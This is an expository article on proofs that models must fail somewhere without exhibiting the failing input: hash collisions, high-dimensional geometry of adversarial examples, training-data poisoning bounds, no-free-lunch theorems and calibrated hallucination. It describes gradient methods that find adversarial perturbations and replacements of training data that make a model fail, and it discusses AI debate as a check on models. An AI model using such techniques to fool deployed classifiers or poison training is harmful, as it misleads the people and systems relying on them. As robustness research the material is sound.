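# Arguments that an AI model must fail on some input, made without showing the input

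## What it means to claim a failure without showing one

A machine-learning model fails on an input when its output breaks some stated standard, as when an image classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. People usually show that a model fails by giving an input on which it does. Some mathematical arguments instead use the size or shape of the space of possible inputs to prove that every model of a given kind must fail somewhere, without identifying an input on which any particular model fails. Researchers have built such arguments from high-dimensional geometry, counting, and the incompleteness theorems of logic. They disagree about how much weight the conclusion deserves compared with a demonstrated failure.

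The simplest argument of this type concerns a hash function rather than a learned model. SHA-256, a US federal standard that much software uses to check that files are intact, turns a message of almost any length into a 256-bit string, or fingerprint. There are 2^256 possible fingerprints and 2^257 messages of exactly 257 bits, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two messages must share a fingerprint. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. The argument proves that a collision exists without identifying the two messages.

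As of December 2026, nobody has published a credible collision for the full SHA-256 hash function. SHA-256 processes each block of a message in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress on versions with fewer steps. In 2011, Mendel, Nad and Schläffer produced colliding messages for 27 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended practical attacks to 35 steps. Within days, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on 38 steps that needs about 2^104.3 computations, which would take some 800,000 years at a billion billion computations a second. In late November, the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the Ethereum cryptocurrency, still put the best attack at 38 of the 64 steps, according to HeadTopics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256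 Hash Function For Network Security*. One vulnerability notice, OffSeq's *First verified SHA-256 second-preimage collision*, reports a second input with the same hash as the header of Bitcoin's first block, but the Foundation's later figure contradicts it.

Cryptanalysts can produce a colliding pair for 35 steps. For 38 steps, they have a method that nobody can carry out in full. For all 64, they have the pigeonhole argument, which shows that a pair exists, and blind search, which would take around 2^128 hashes to find one.

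The same argument applies to much weaker functions. The old Unix utility `sum` gives each file a 16-bit checksum, so any 2^16 + 1 files must include two with the same value, as McPherrin (2019) observes in *Colliding the sum checksum*. A laptop can check 65,537 files, but it doesn't need to. The utility adds each byte to a counter and rotates the counter's bits between additions. Anyone can reverse those operations, and McPherrin wrote a tool that gives a file whatever checksum the user wants. Pigeonhole reasoning is equally valid for `sum` and SHA-256, but `sum` is useless for security because anyone can produce a colliding pair, while SHA-256 protects much of the internet because nobody can.

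### Three strengths of claim

A *witness* is a specific input on which the model fails, and anyone can check it by running the model. For a hash function, the witness is a pair of different messages with the same hash. The *failure set* is the set of all inputs on which a given model fails by a stated criterion. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) let the criterion be any undesired event that depends on the model, the input and the correct answer. A *non-constructive failure claim* is a claim that a failing input exists, supported by an argument that does not produce one. Logicians use "non-constructive" more strictly, and some would object to applying it to SHA-256, because a computer that hashed 2^256 + 1 different messages would be certain to find a collision. No computer will ever hash that many messages, and the practical sense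 of the word is the one that matters for testing models.

Write F for the failure set and μ for the probability distribution from which inputs come. Someone might claim any of the following:

- F is not empty, so some failure exists.
- μ(F) ≥ p for a stated p, so failures make up at least that share of inputs.
- A particular input x₀ belongs to F.

These claims are ordered by how much they help a sceptic find a failure. A tester who knows only that F, the set of failing inputs, is not empty doesn't know where to look or when to give up. If the tester also knows that at least one input in a thousand fails, drawing 3,000 inputs at random leaves only about a 5% chance of missing every failure. If the tester is given a specific failing input x₀, checking it takes a single run. But a later claim in this order doesn't always imply the earlier ones. Knowing x₀ proves that F is not empty, but it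 doesn't show what share of inputs fail, because F might contain nothing else.

A high failure rate doesn't always lead to a witness either. SHA-256 gives each message a 256-bit fingerprint, so of the 2^512 messages of 512 bits, at most 2^256 can have a fingerprint to themselves. A message picked at random therefore collides with another, except with probability at most 2^-256. But nobody can find the other message, and without it, running SHA-256 can't show that the chosen message collides with anything. Random testing produces a witness only if the tester can recognise a failure. For an image classifier, that usually requires a person who can say what the picture shows.

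### Classifiers, distances and adversarial examples

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a 784-dimensional cube. A classifier f assigns a label to every point in the cube, including points that are meaningless static, and so divides the cube into one region per label. The correct labels, written c, divide the cube differently. For a classifier judged on accuracy, the failure set is the set of points where f and c disagree, which the literature calls the error region.

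Much of the work on such failures concerns inputs close to ordinary ones, and "close" depends on how distance is measured. Three measures are common. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. The third measure is the number of pixels changed. These measures can rank the same changes differently. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.01, which nobody would notice, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of 0.28 and a count of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three measures. A claim that a failure lies "within a small distance" therefore means little without a stated measure.

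An *adversarial example* is, roughly, an input within a small stated distance of an ordinary one that the model gets wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions of "gets wrong", following a taxonomy by Dimitrios Diochnos and colleagues. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one.

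- *Prediction change*: the model's answer moves, so f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- *Error region*: the model's answer on the altered input is false, so f(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- *Corrupted instance*: the model's answer on the altered input differs from the truth about the original, so f(x′) ≠ c(x).

For most images the choice hardly matters. If the model was right about x, and the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows, all three conditions amount to the same thing. They come apart near a true class boundary. Take a handwritten 7 whose top bar is so short that it only just counts as a 7. Shave a few pixels off the bar and the picture becomes, correctly, a 1. The model can respond in four ways:

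| Answer on the original (truly 7) | Answer on the altered image (truly 1) | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | 7 | no | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 7 | yes | yes | no |

In the top row, the model classifies both the original and the altered image correctly, but two of the three definitions still count the altered image as an adversarial example. In the row below, the model fails to detect a real change in what the picture shows, and only the error-region definition counts the altered image as an adversarial example. Mahloujifar and colleagues also object that the corrupted-instance definition does not guarantee a misclassified input, though they accept that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification.

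The choice of definition affects how much an impossibility theorem shows. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, so a theorem that uses this definition must assume that the model makes some errors. Prediction-change theorems can also cover perfect classifiers, but a perfect classifier labels its "adversarial examples" correctly, so it is not obvious that they should count as failures.

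### Why a small failure set can be close to everything

The geometric arguments are based on the *ε-expansion* of a set of inputs A, which is A together with every point within distance ε of it. If A is the error region, its ε-expansion contains the inputs that the model either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of at most ε. Researchers call the share of inputs in this expansion the adversarial risk, and it can be far larger than the ordinary error rate.

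How much larger a set's ε-expansion is than the set itself depends on the space. On a map, a narrow strip along a country's border adds little to its area, but in many high-dimensional spaces the corresponding strip contains nearly everything outside the original set. This property, called *concentration of measure*, means that the ε-expansion of any set holding half the probability holds nearly all of it, even for small ε.

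The standard illustration is a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, 5% of its surface lies within a height of 0.05 above or below the equator. In n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. A random point's height is one of these coordinates, so it is typically about 1/√n. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, and fewer than one point in 100,000 lies further than 0.05 from the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

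Now let A be the southern hemisphere, which holds exactly half the points. All but a few points per million lie in A or within barely more than 0.05 of its edge, although two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Every other set holding half the sphere has an ε-expansion at least as large. This follows from an *isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem about which sets of a given size have the smallest ε-expansion.

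Counting changed pixels gives a similar result. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is coloured black or white by a coin toss, and A is the set of images with at most 5,000 black pixels. The number of black pixels is usually close to 5,000, because its standard deviation is only 50. Changing at most 200 pixels, 2% of the image, brings all but about three images in 100,000 into A. The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so larger images need a smaller fraction of their pixels changed.

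The theorems need a further step because an error region is normally much smaller than half the space. They also assume that the data is spread out something like points on a sphere, which may not hold for photographs. They yield no witness because the isoperimetric inequality uses only the size of A, not its location. A researcher can therefore know that almost every input lies within a small step of an error without knowing the direction of that step for any of them.

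### What a judge can check

How useful it is to know that a model fails on some input, without knowing which one, depends partly on who has to act on that knowledge. In AI debate, a scheme that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers to a question that is too hard for the judge, who may be a person. When one debater makes a large claim, the other picks out the part it disputes, and the first breaks that part into smaller claims. They continue until they reach an *elementary claim*, one simple enough for the judge to check directly, so the judge never has to assess the whole argument. Suppose the question is whether a classifier reads every stop sign correctly. A debater with a failing input can show the judge a picture and claim that the classifier labels it "speed limit". The judge can check this by looking at the picture and running the classifier.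 A debater who can prove that such a picture exists, but can't produce one, has no elementary claim to offer. The judge might manage to follow the proof line by line, but it starts from a premise about how all possible pictures of stop signs are distributed, which nobody can check by looking.

Some researchers hold that failure is certain where the mathematics applies, even if no one has found the input. Others hold that only a demonstrated failure should count against a model, because an existence claim alone doesn't distinguish a strong system from a weak one. Colliding inputs exist for SHA-256 as well as for a worthless checksum. A third view is that a failure claim should state a rate, because people who rely on a model need to know how often it will go wrong.

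## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes failures certain

By 2018, researchers had proposed many ways to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, and other researchers had broken most of them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, list a series of defences that stronger attacks broke, including a group presented that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers mostly attributed adversarial examples to the networks' design or training. Several teams working in 2018 looked instead at the space of possible inputs. If they are right, no new design will eliminate adversarial examples where the teams' assumptions hold. At best, making a model far more accurate will push them slightly further away.

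### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*) tested the idea on a problem with indisputable right answers. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, which can be done by adding up the squares of its 500 numbers.

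The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point on a sphere and taking up to 1,000 small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After each step they pulled the point back onto its sphere, so the correct answer never changed. The search found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

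These errors are witnesses, meaning specific inputs on which the model fails. A theorem in the same paper explains why they lie so close to typical points on the inner sphere. Let p be a model's accuracy on that sphere (at least one half), n the dimension, and Φ(t) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For any model, the mean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error there is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

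The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which shows that among all error sets of a given size, a cap around one pole is the furthest from other points on average. One coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins about 2.33/√n above the equator, or about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Almost every point lies near the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from the nearest error if the errors form a cap, and closer on average if they are arranged any other way.

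By the same formula, doubling that distance to 0.21 requires cutting the model's error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the mean distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, so only a lower error rate could have increased the distance much.

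But the theorem applies only if the error rate is above zero, and 20 million correct answers don't show that it is. The same paper describes a simpler network that squares its inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it is perfect if and only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When the team trained it on an unlimited supply of points, it became perfect and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range (394, according to a figure caption).

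A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker can instead put the length on the axes with bad coefficients. If any coefficient is above 1, the network assigns the point at distance 1 along that axis to the outer sphere, although it is on the inner one. The team estimated this network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Random testing would almost certainly not find such an error, yet by the formula the average point lies within about 0.41 of one.

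The spheres don't force every classifier to fail, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies them robustly. Some common methods do badly because of how they work. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the outer sphere because a random outer point is closer to an inner point (about 1.64 away) than to another outer point (about 1.84). Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that their theorem applies directly to real images, because they found a gap between theory and practice on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

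### The sphere theorem, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that does not assume the classifier already makes errors. Suppose the inputs of each class are spread over the unit sphere in n dimensions, and a classifier gives every point on the sphere a label. The theorem applies to any class c whose label covers at most half the sphere, which excludes at most one class. Let V_c be the highest density of class c relative to the uniform density, so that V_c = 1 means the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere. Distances are measured along the surface. The proof has five steps.

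1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. The rest of the sphere, R̄, covers at least half of it.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of R̄ is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere.
3. The ε-expansion of a half-sphere leaves out at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. Call a point of class c safe if the classifier labels it c and also labels every point within ε of it c. A safe point is outside the ε-expansion of R̄, so safe points occupy at most the share in step 3.
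5. The class puts at most V_c times as much probability on any region as the uniform distribution does. A random member of class c is therefore safe with probability at most V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The classifier either gets every other member of the class wrong already or would answer differently after a move of at most ε.

If n = 10,001 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −12.5 and the bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times V_c. With V_c = 1, at most 2.3 points in a million are safe. The bound is loose, since the true figure for an exact half-sphere is about 0.3 in a million. With V_c = 10⁶, the bound on the safe share is 2.3, which gives no information because a share cannot exceed 1.

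In high dimensions, a class can easily reach a density a million times the uniform one. If all its members have the same signs on 20 of their 10,001 coordinates and are otherwise spread evenly, V_c is 2²⁰, or just over a million. Supporters of the geometric view can reasonably reply that raising ε from 0.05 to 0.073 brings the safe share back to about two in a million, even with V_c = 10⁶. A modest increase in ε is enough to offset any fixed V_c, however large. The theorem stops being useful only if V_c grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, if the class fixes the signs of 5,000 coordinates, the bound is empty until ε passes 0.83, more than half the distance between two random points on the sphere.

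The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because it uses the corrupted-instance definition. For such a classifier, it shows only that nearly every input is close to a true boundary between classes.

Like other isoperimetric arguments, the proof uses only the size of R̄, so it doesn't identify a specific failing input or the few safe points.

### From spheres to images

Images lie in an n-dimensional cube, where n is the number of pixel values, rather than on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube by relating it to Gaussian noise. Applying the standard normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π). The ε-expansion of a set in the cube is therefore at least as large as the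 √(2π)·ε-expansion of the matching set in Gaussian space, where an isoperimetric inequality is known.

Let U_c be the highest density of class c in the cube, with 1 again meaning an even spread. If the classifier gives the label c to at most half the cube, a random member of the class is safe from ℓ2 changes of size ε with probability at most U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent because a factor of ½ went missing in the appendix. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct this as a typo. The printed version is false. For example, let the classifier split a cube of several thousand dimensions into images of above-average and below-average brightness, and let U_c = 1. At ε = 2, about 2.1 images in a trillion are safe, but the printed bound is less than one in a trillion.

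The corrected bound is still very strong for large images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and two random points in the cube of all such images are about 158 apart. If an attacker can move an image by a distance of ε = 2, the safe share is at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ times U_c. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.005, just over one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. If the attacker can instead alter up to k coordinates, the bound is 2U_c·exp(−k²/n). With n = 10,000, k = 400 and U_c = 1, fewer than three images in ten million are safe.

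The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ distance, which many attacks use. The formula is the same as for ℓ2, but no two points in the cube are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so only values of ε below 1 matter. At ε = 0.03, a typical limit for an unnoticeable change, the bound exceeds 1 even with U_c = 1, so it guarantees nothing. At ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, it guarantees nothing once U_c reaches 7. Adding pixels doesn't strengthen the bound, because n does not appear in the formula.

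A better proof wouldn't change this. A classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel is darker than mid-grey shows why. The images it labels dark fill half the cube, and their ℓ∞ expansion by 0.03 fills 53% of it, whatever the number of pixels. The same half expands just as slowly in ℓ2, but an ℓ2 change of size 2 is tiny for a large image and far more than is needed to change this classifier's output. Shafahi and colleagues get a slightly stronger result when there are many classes. With 1,000 labels, at least one covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that class's images are spread evenly over its region, a sharper form of their bound shows that an ℓ∞ change of 0.03 defeats the classifier on a little over a fifth of them.

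Shafahi and colleagues also calculated how much of the cube a class must occupy to guarantee that at least one of its members has an adversarial example. For ℓ2 changes of size 10, the fraction is only about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. This condition is stricter than it appears, because in 150,528 dimensions a smaller cube with sides of 0.998 has about that volume. The guarantee doesn't cover a class confined to even a slightly smaller box.

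### A small error rate that spreads to nearly every input

Mahloujifar and colleagues required only that the space be concentrated, not that it have a special shape. Their theorem uses the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of it. The theorem applies when a model's error region E has probability greater than α(b₁) for some distance b₁.

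The proof expands the error region E twice. If the b₁-expansion of E held at most half the space, the set S of points outside it would hold at least half, and the b₁-expansion of S would miss at most α(b₁). Since E is larger than α(b₁), some error would then lie within b₁ of a point in S. But every point in S is further than b₁ from every error, so the b₁-expansion of E must hold more than half the space. Expanding it again by b₂ then reaches all but at most α(b₂) of the inputs.

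Putting the half-sphere bound from step 3 into this theorem, again with n = 10,001, gives the following distances.

| Model's error rate | Distance within which more than half of inputs have an error | Distance within which 99.9% of inputs have an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| 1 in a million | 0.052 | 0.088 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.074 | 0.110 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten billion less than doubles the distance in the last column. This is the strongest form of the argument that failure is inevitable, because it starts from a small error rate that the model is already admitted to have and shows that nearly every input is close to an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, which counts only inputs the model actually gets wrong, so their theorem, unlike those of Shafahi and colleagues, doesn't apply to a perfect model.

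Many spaces are concentrated, including the sphere, the solid ball, the cube, Gaussian noise, the rotations of n-dimensional space, the orderings of n objects, and any list of n independent items when distance means the number of items changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be concentrated than not, but they leave open whether the space of real images is concentrated.

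The theorem also applies to training data. A training set of m independent examples is a list of m items, so the space of training sets is concentrated too. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm produces a model that fails on one chosen test input for 1% of possible training sets. With a million examples, an attacker can raise the chance of failure to 99% by replacing about 3,000 of them, or 0.3%, with other correctly labeled examples. The proof shows that such replacements exist but gives no method for finding them.

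### Data generated from Gaussian noise

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, but programs can generate realistic ones. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) therefore assumed that images come from a generator g, which turns d random numbers from a standard normal distribution into an image. They also assumed that g is smooth, so that moving its input by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t for some constant L.

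If no label covers more than half the generated images, then for any label, the random inputs to g that lead to other labels hold at least half the probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most inputs are therefore within a short distance of them. A step of length 2 reaches a different label for more than 80% of inputs (and for at least 95% when two labels are equally common), and it moves the image by at most 2L. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the random inputs, a typical image has length about √d. For L = 1, the change is then at most 2% of the image's length when d = 10,000, but it can reach 20%, which is not subtle, when d = 100.

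The altered image is also one that the generator could have produced, so a classifier can't avoid the problem by rejecting unnatural images. A related theorem covers two models. If they disagree on at most 1% of images and no label comes too close to covering half of the images, then for at least 80% of images a single change of size 2L alters both models' answers. Attackers had already noticed that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Neither theorem identifies the change, and both use the prediction-change definition, so a changed answer counts as a failure even if the new answer is right.

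Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real networks, using generators with 100 random inputs. On photographs of house numbers, the theorem guaranteed that at least a quarter of images had an adversarial change no larger than 36% of the length of a typical image. For the same share of images, changes of about 3% fooled the networks, even when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the guaranteed size was 10%, and changes of less than 1% fooled the networks. Geometry allows classifiers to be much more robust than these were. Part of the gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness, as the team acknowledged, but on these data the theorem doesn't explain why the networks were so fragile.

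The theorem applies to every classifier, including people. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very many random inputs, small changes to them would fool people on any task of classifying them. Fawzi and colleagues themselves conclude that if people are robust to small changes, no generator of that kind can describe natural images. A defender of the geometric view has to accept that human vision is fragile or give up the assumption that natural images come from such a generator.

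### Theorems about the network instead of the data

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) objected to all these arguments. Real pictures of cats may make up only a tiny fraction of the region of inputs that a network labels "cat", and they could all lie far from its edge even though most of the region lies near it. The researchers therefore made no assumption about the data and based their argument on the structure of the network.

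The argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its scores for the m classes are linear functions of the input within each piece of the input space. Changing m input values is then usually enough to move the m scores in any desired direction. The method starts from an input x and a target score for each class. It adjusts the same few values in small steps, recalculating whenever it enters a new piece, until the network gives the target scores. The result differs from x in only about m places. On a network for MNIST, which has 10 classes and 784 pixels, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways switched the network from confidently classifying an image as one digit to confidently classifying it as any other.

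This argument does produce a specific input on which the model fails, but it is weak because it lets inputs take any real value. The changed pixels may be darker than black or brighter than white, so the input may not be an image. Shamir and colleagues also lacked a complete proof in places, where they relied on experiments and assumptions about typical networks.

Other researchers have studied networks with random weights, as networks have before training. The simplest has a single list w of standard normal weights and classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. If x has d coordinates, the size of w·x is usually about the length of x, while w has length about √d. The shortest change to x that flips the sign is therefore about 1/√d of the length of x, or 1% when d = 10,000. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves nearly the same result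 for random networks of several layers, provided that each layer is narrower than the one before. It also proves that gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the network's slope, finds the change.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random two-layer network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to more layers and replaces the earlier requirement that layers get narrower with a much milder one. Later work by Montanari and Wu removed the restriction on width.

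Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers these networks using an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. An input has n positions, with d numbers, or channels, at each. Applying the same rotation to the numbers at every position gives a rotated copy of the input. Random first-layer weights have the same distribution after any rotation, so a random network's output has the same distribution on the original input as on a randomly rotated copy.

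Suppose also that the activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of their input reverses the sign of their output. Then the network's output is positive or zero on at least half of the rotated copies, and negative or zero on at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality, nearly every copy is close to both sets, so the original is too, with high probability. Daniely proved a similar theorem for ReLU networks of constant depth.

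The distance in these theorems shrinks as the number of channels grows, and a colour photograph has only three, far too few for the guarantee to be useful. Daniely also notes that his paper, unlike earlier ones in this line, gives no algorithm for finding the change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supplied one six months later. It proves that, for random convolutional networks of constant depth whose layers don't widen too quickly, a single gradient step finds an adversarial example at essentially the smallest possible distance.

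Results about random networks are limited in a different way, because these networks haven't been trained on any task and their outputs can't be right or wrong. "Adversarial" here means only that a small change to the input flips the output's sign. Training could remove or preserve this sensitivity. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained networks, but those networks have only two layers.

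### The escapes that Shafahi and colleagues list

Shafahi and colleagues describe several ways around their theorems. The most important is high density. The theorems lose their force if U_c grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as it does for a *localized distribution*, one with most of its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. Real images might even lie on a thin surface inside the cube, which would make U_c infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every image gives the surface some thickness, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. The density may still be enormous after that, so judging whether the reply succeeds requires measurements of real data.

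The proofs assume that every point in the cube gets a class label, including the meaningless static that fills most of it, but a classifier can also answer "don't know" to anything unfamiliar. The labelled regions may then be small and far apart, and an attacker may have no short path from one to another. The attacker can still push an ordinary image into the "don't know" region. For some uses this is an improvement, since a door lock that fails to recognise its owner is less dangerous than one that opens for a stranger. But it is still dangerous for a self-driving car to stop recognising stop signs.

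Another possibility is to simplify the image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it or using fewer brightness levels. This could help if the simpler images have fewer dimensions but are no more densely packed, and if the classifier stays accurate on them. Finally, even if adversarial examples exist, they might be too hard for attackers to compute. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed. Every classification problem has a limit on how robust any classifier can be, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

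## Counting, no-free-lunch and incompleteness arguments that a model must fail

The geometric theorems depend on how people measure the distance between inputs. Other arguments that a model must fail need no distance, because they rest on counting the labellings a learner might face, the facts it has never seen, or the programs that could produce a prompt.

### The average over all labellings

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem for learning algorithms. It shows that all algorithms have the same error rate on inputs outside the training set, averaged with equal weight over every possible way of labelling the inputs. By this measure, no algorithm does better than random guessing.

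For example, suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of ten. There are 64 ways to label the other six. Whatever the learner predicts for one of those six, it is right under 32 of the 64 labellings. It therefore makes three errors on average across the 64 labellings, and all six predictions are right under only one of them.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) describes the result as only an existence theorem, because it doesn't construct the distributions on which a given model does badly. In the small case, anyone can construct such a distribution by running the trained learner on the six unseen inputs and labeling each one with the opposite of the learner's prediction, so that it gets all six wrong. But this task was invented to defeat the learner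 and isn't the one it was built for. If the true label is the first bit, a learner that prefers simple rules can get all six right.

Useful tasks have this kind of structure, which almost all possible labellings lack. Of all the ways to sort black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels into two classes, programs shorter than a trillion bits can compute fewer than one in 2^(10^235). Wolpert's average therefore gives nearly all its weight to labellings that look random. People who label handwritten digits, however, give nearly identical images the same label.

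A textbook version of the theorem concerns a single task instead of an average over tasks. For any learner whose training set covers less than half of the possible inputs, there is a task that some classifier solves perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of having an error rate of at least 1/8. The task again depends on the learner, so the theorem doesn't show that the learner fails on a particular task chosen in advance.

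### A geometric theorem with the same name

Elvis Dohmatob's main result, published in 2019 as a "Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness", is a concentration argument like those of Mahloujifar and colleagues, but with a different condition on the data. It involves no average over labellings. The name comes from an earlier result by other researchers about a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as Dohmatob (2018) explains in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, the preprint of the same work.

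The condition is Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Let μ be the distribution of one class and ν any other distribution. The Wasserstein distance W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other, and the relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) measures how much ν differs from μ. The class satisfies the condition with noise level σ if W₂(ν, μ) ≤ √(2σ²·KL(ν‖μ)) for every ν.

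Let ν be the class restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate on the class is e, the relative entropy is exactly log(1/e), so the whole class can be moved onto the errors with an average distance of at most σ√(2 log(1/e)). With an error rate of 1%, that is about 3σ. By a related lemma, at most 1% of the class is safe from an attack that can move inputs twice that distance, or about 6σ. For Gaussian noise in 10,000 dimensions, 6σ is about 4% of the typical distance between two points.

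The theorem assumes that the class satisfies Talagrand's inequality, which holds for Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and distributions produced by applying a smooth function to Gaussian noise. It also requires the classifier to make some errors on the class. The theorem doesn't identify a specific input on which the classifier fails, and its strength in practice depends on whether real classes satisfy the inequality with a small σ.

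One of Dohmatob's corollaries wrongly divides the critical distance by √p for ℓ∞ attacks in p dimensions. Suppose a class is Gaussian noise with σ = 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and a classifier errs exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The corollary implies that changing every feature by up to 0.061 leaves at most 1% of the class safe. But such a change causes an error only if the first feature already exceeds about 2.27, so nearly 99% of the class is safe.

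### How often a calibrated model states falsehoods

A better counting argument starts from the data. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling according to those probabilities. It hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often some models hallucinate.

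The limit relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose ten posts describe what people had for lunch. One lunch appears in three posts, two appear in two posts each, and three appear in one post each. If someone holds back one of the ten posts at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine don't mention its lunch. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that an eleventh post describes a new lunch is therefore 30%. In general, the estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

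Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate what, where and when. They assume that the training data contains no falsehoods, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. They call a model calibrated if, among the statements it produces with probability z, the average probability in real text is also z.

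1. Let m be the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about a share m of future text will state facts that the training data lacks.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements a total probability of about m. It can't move much of this onto the statements it has seen. Wherever it gives seen and unseen statements the same probability, the unseen ones take nearly all of the total because there are so many more of them.
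3. The data doesn't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and most are false. Nearly all of m therefore goes to falsehoods.

With n training documents, the simplest form of the result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

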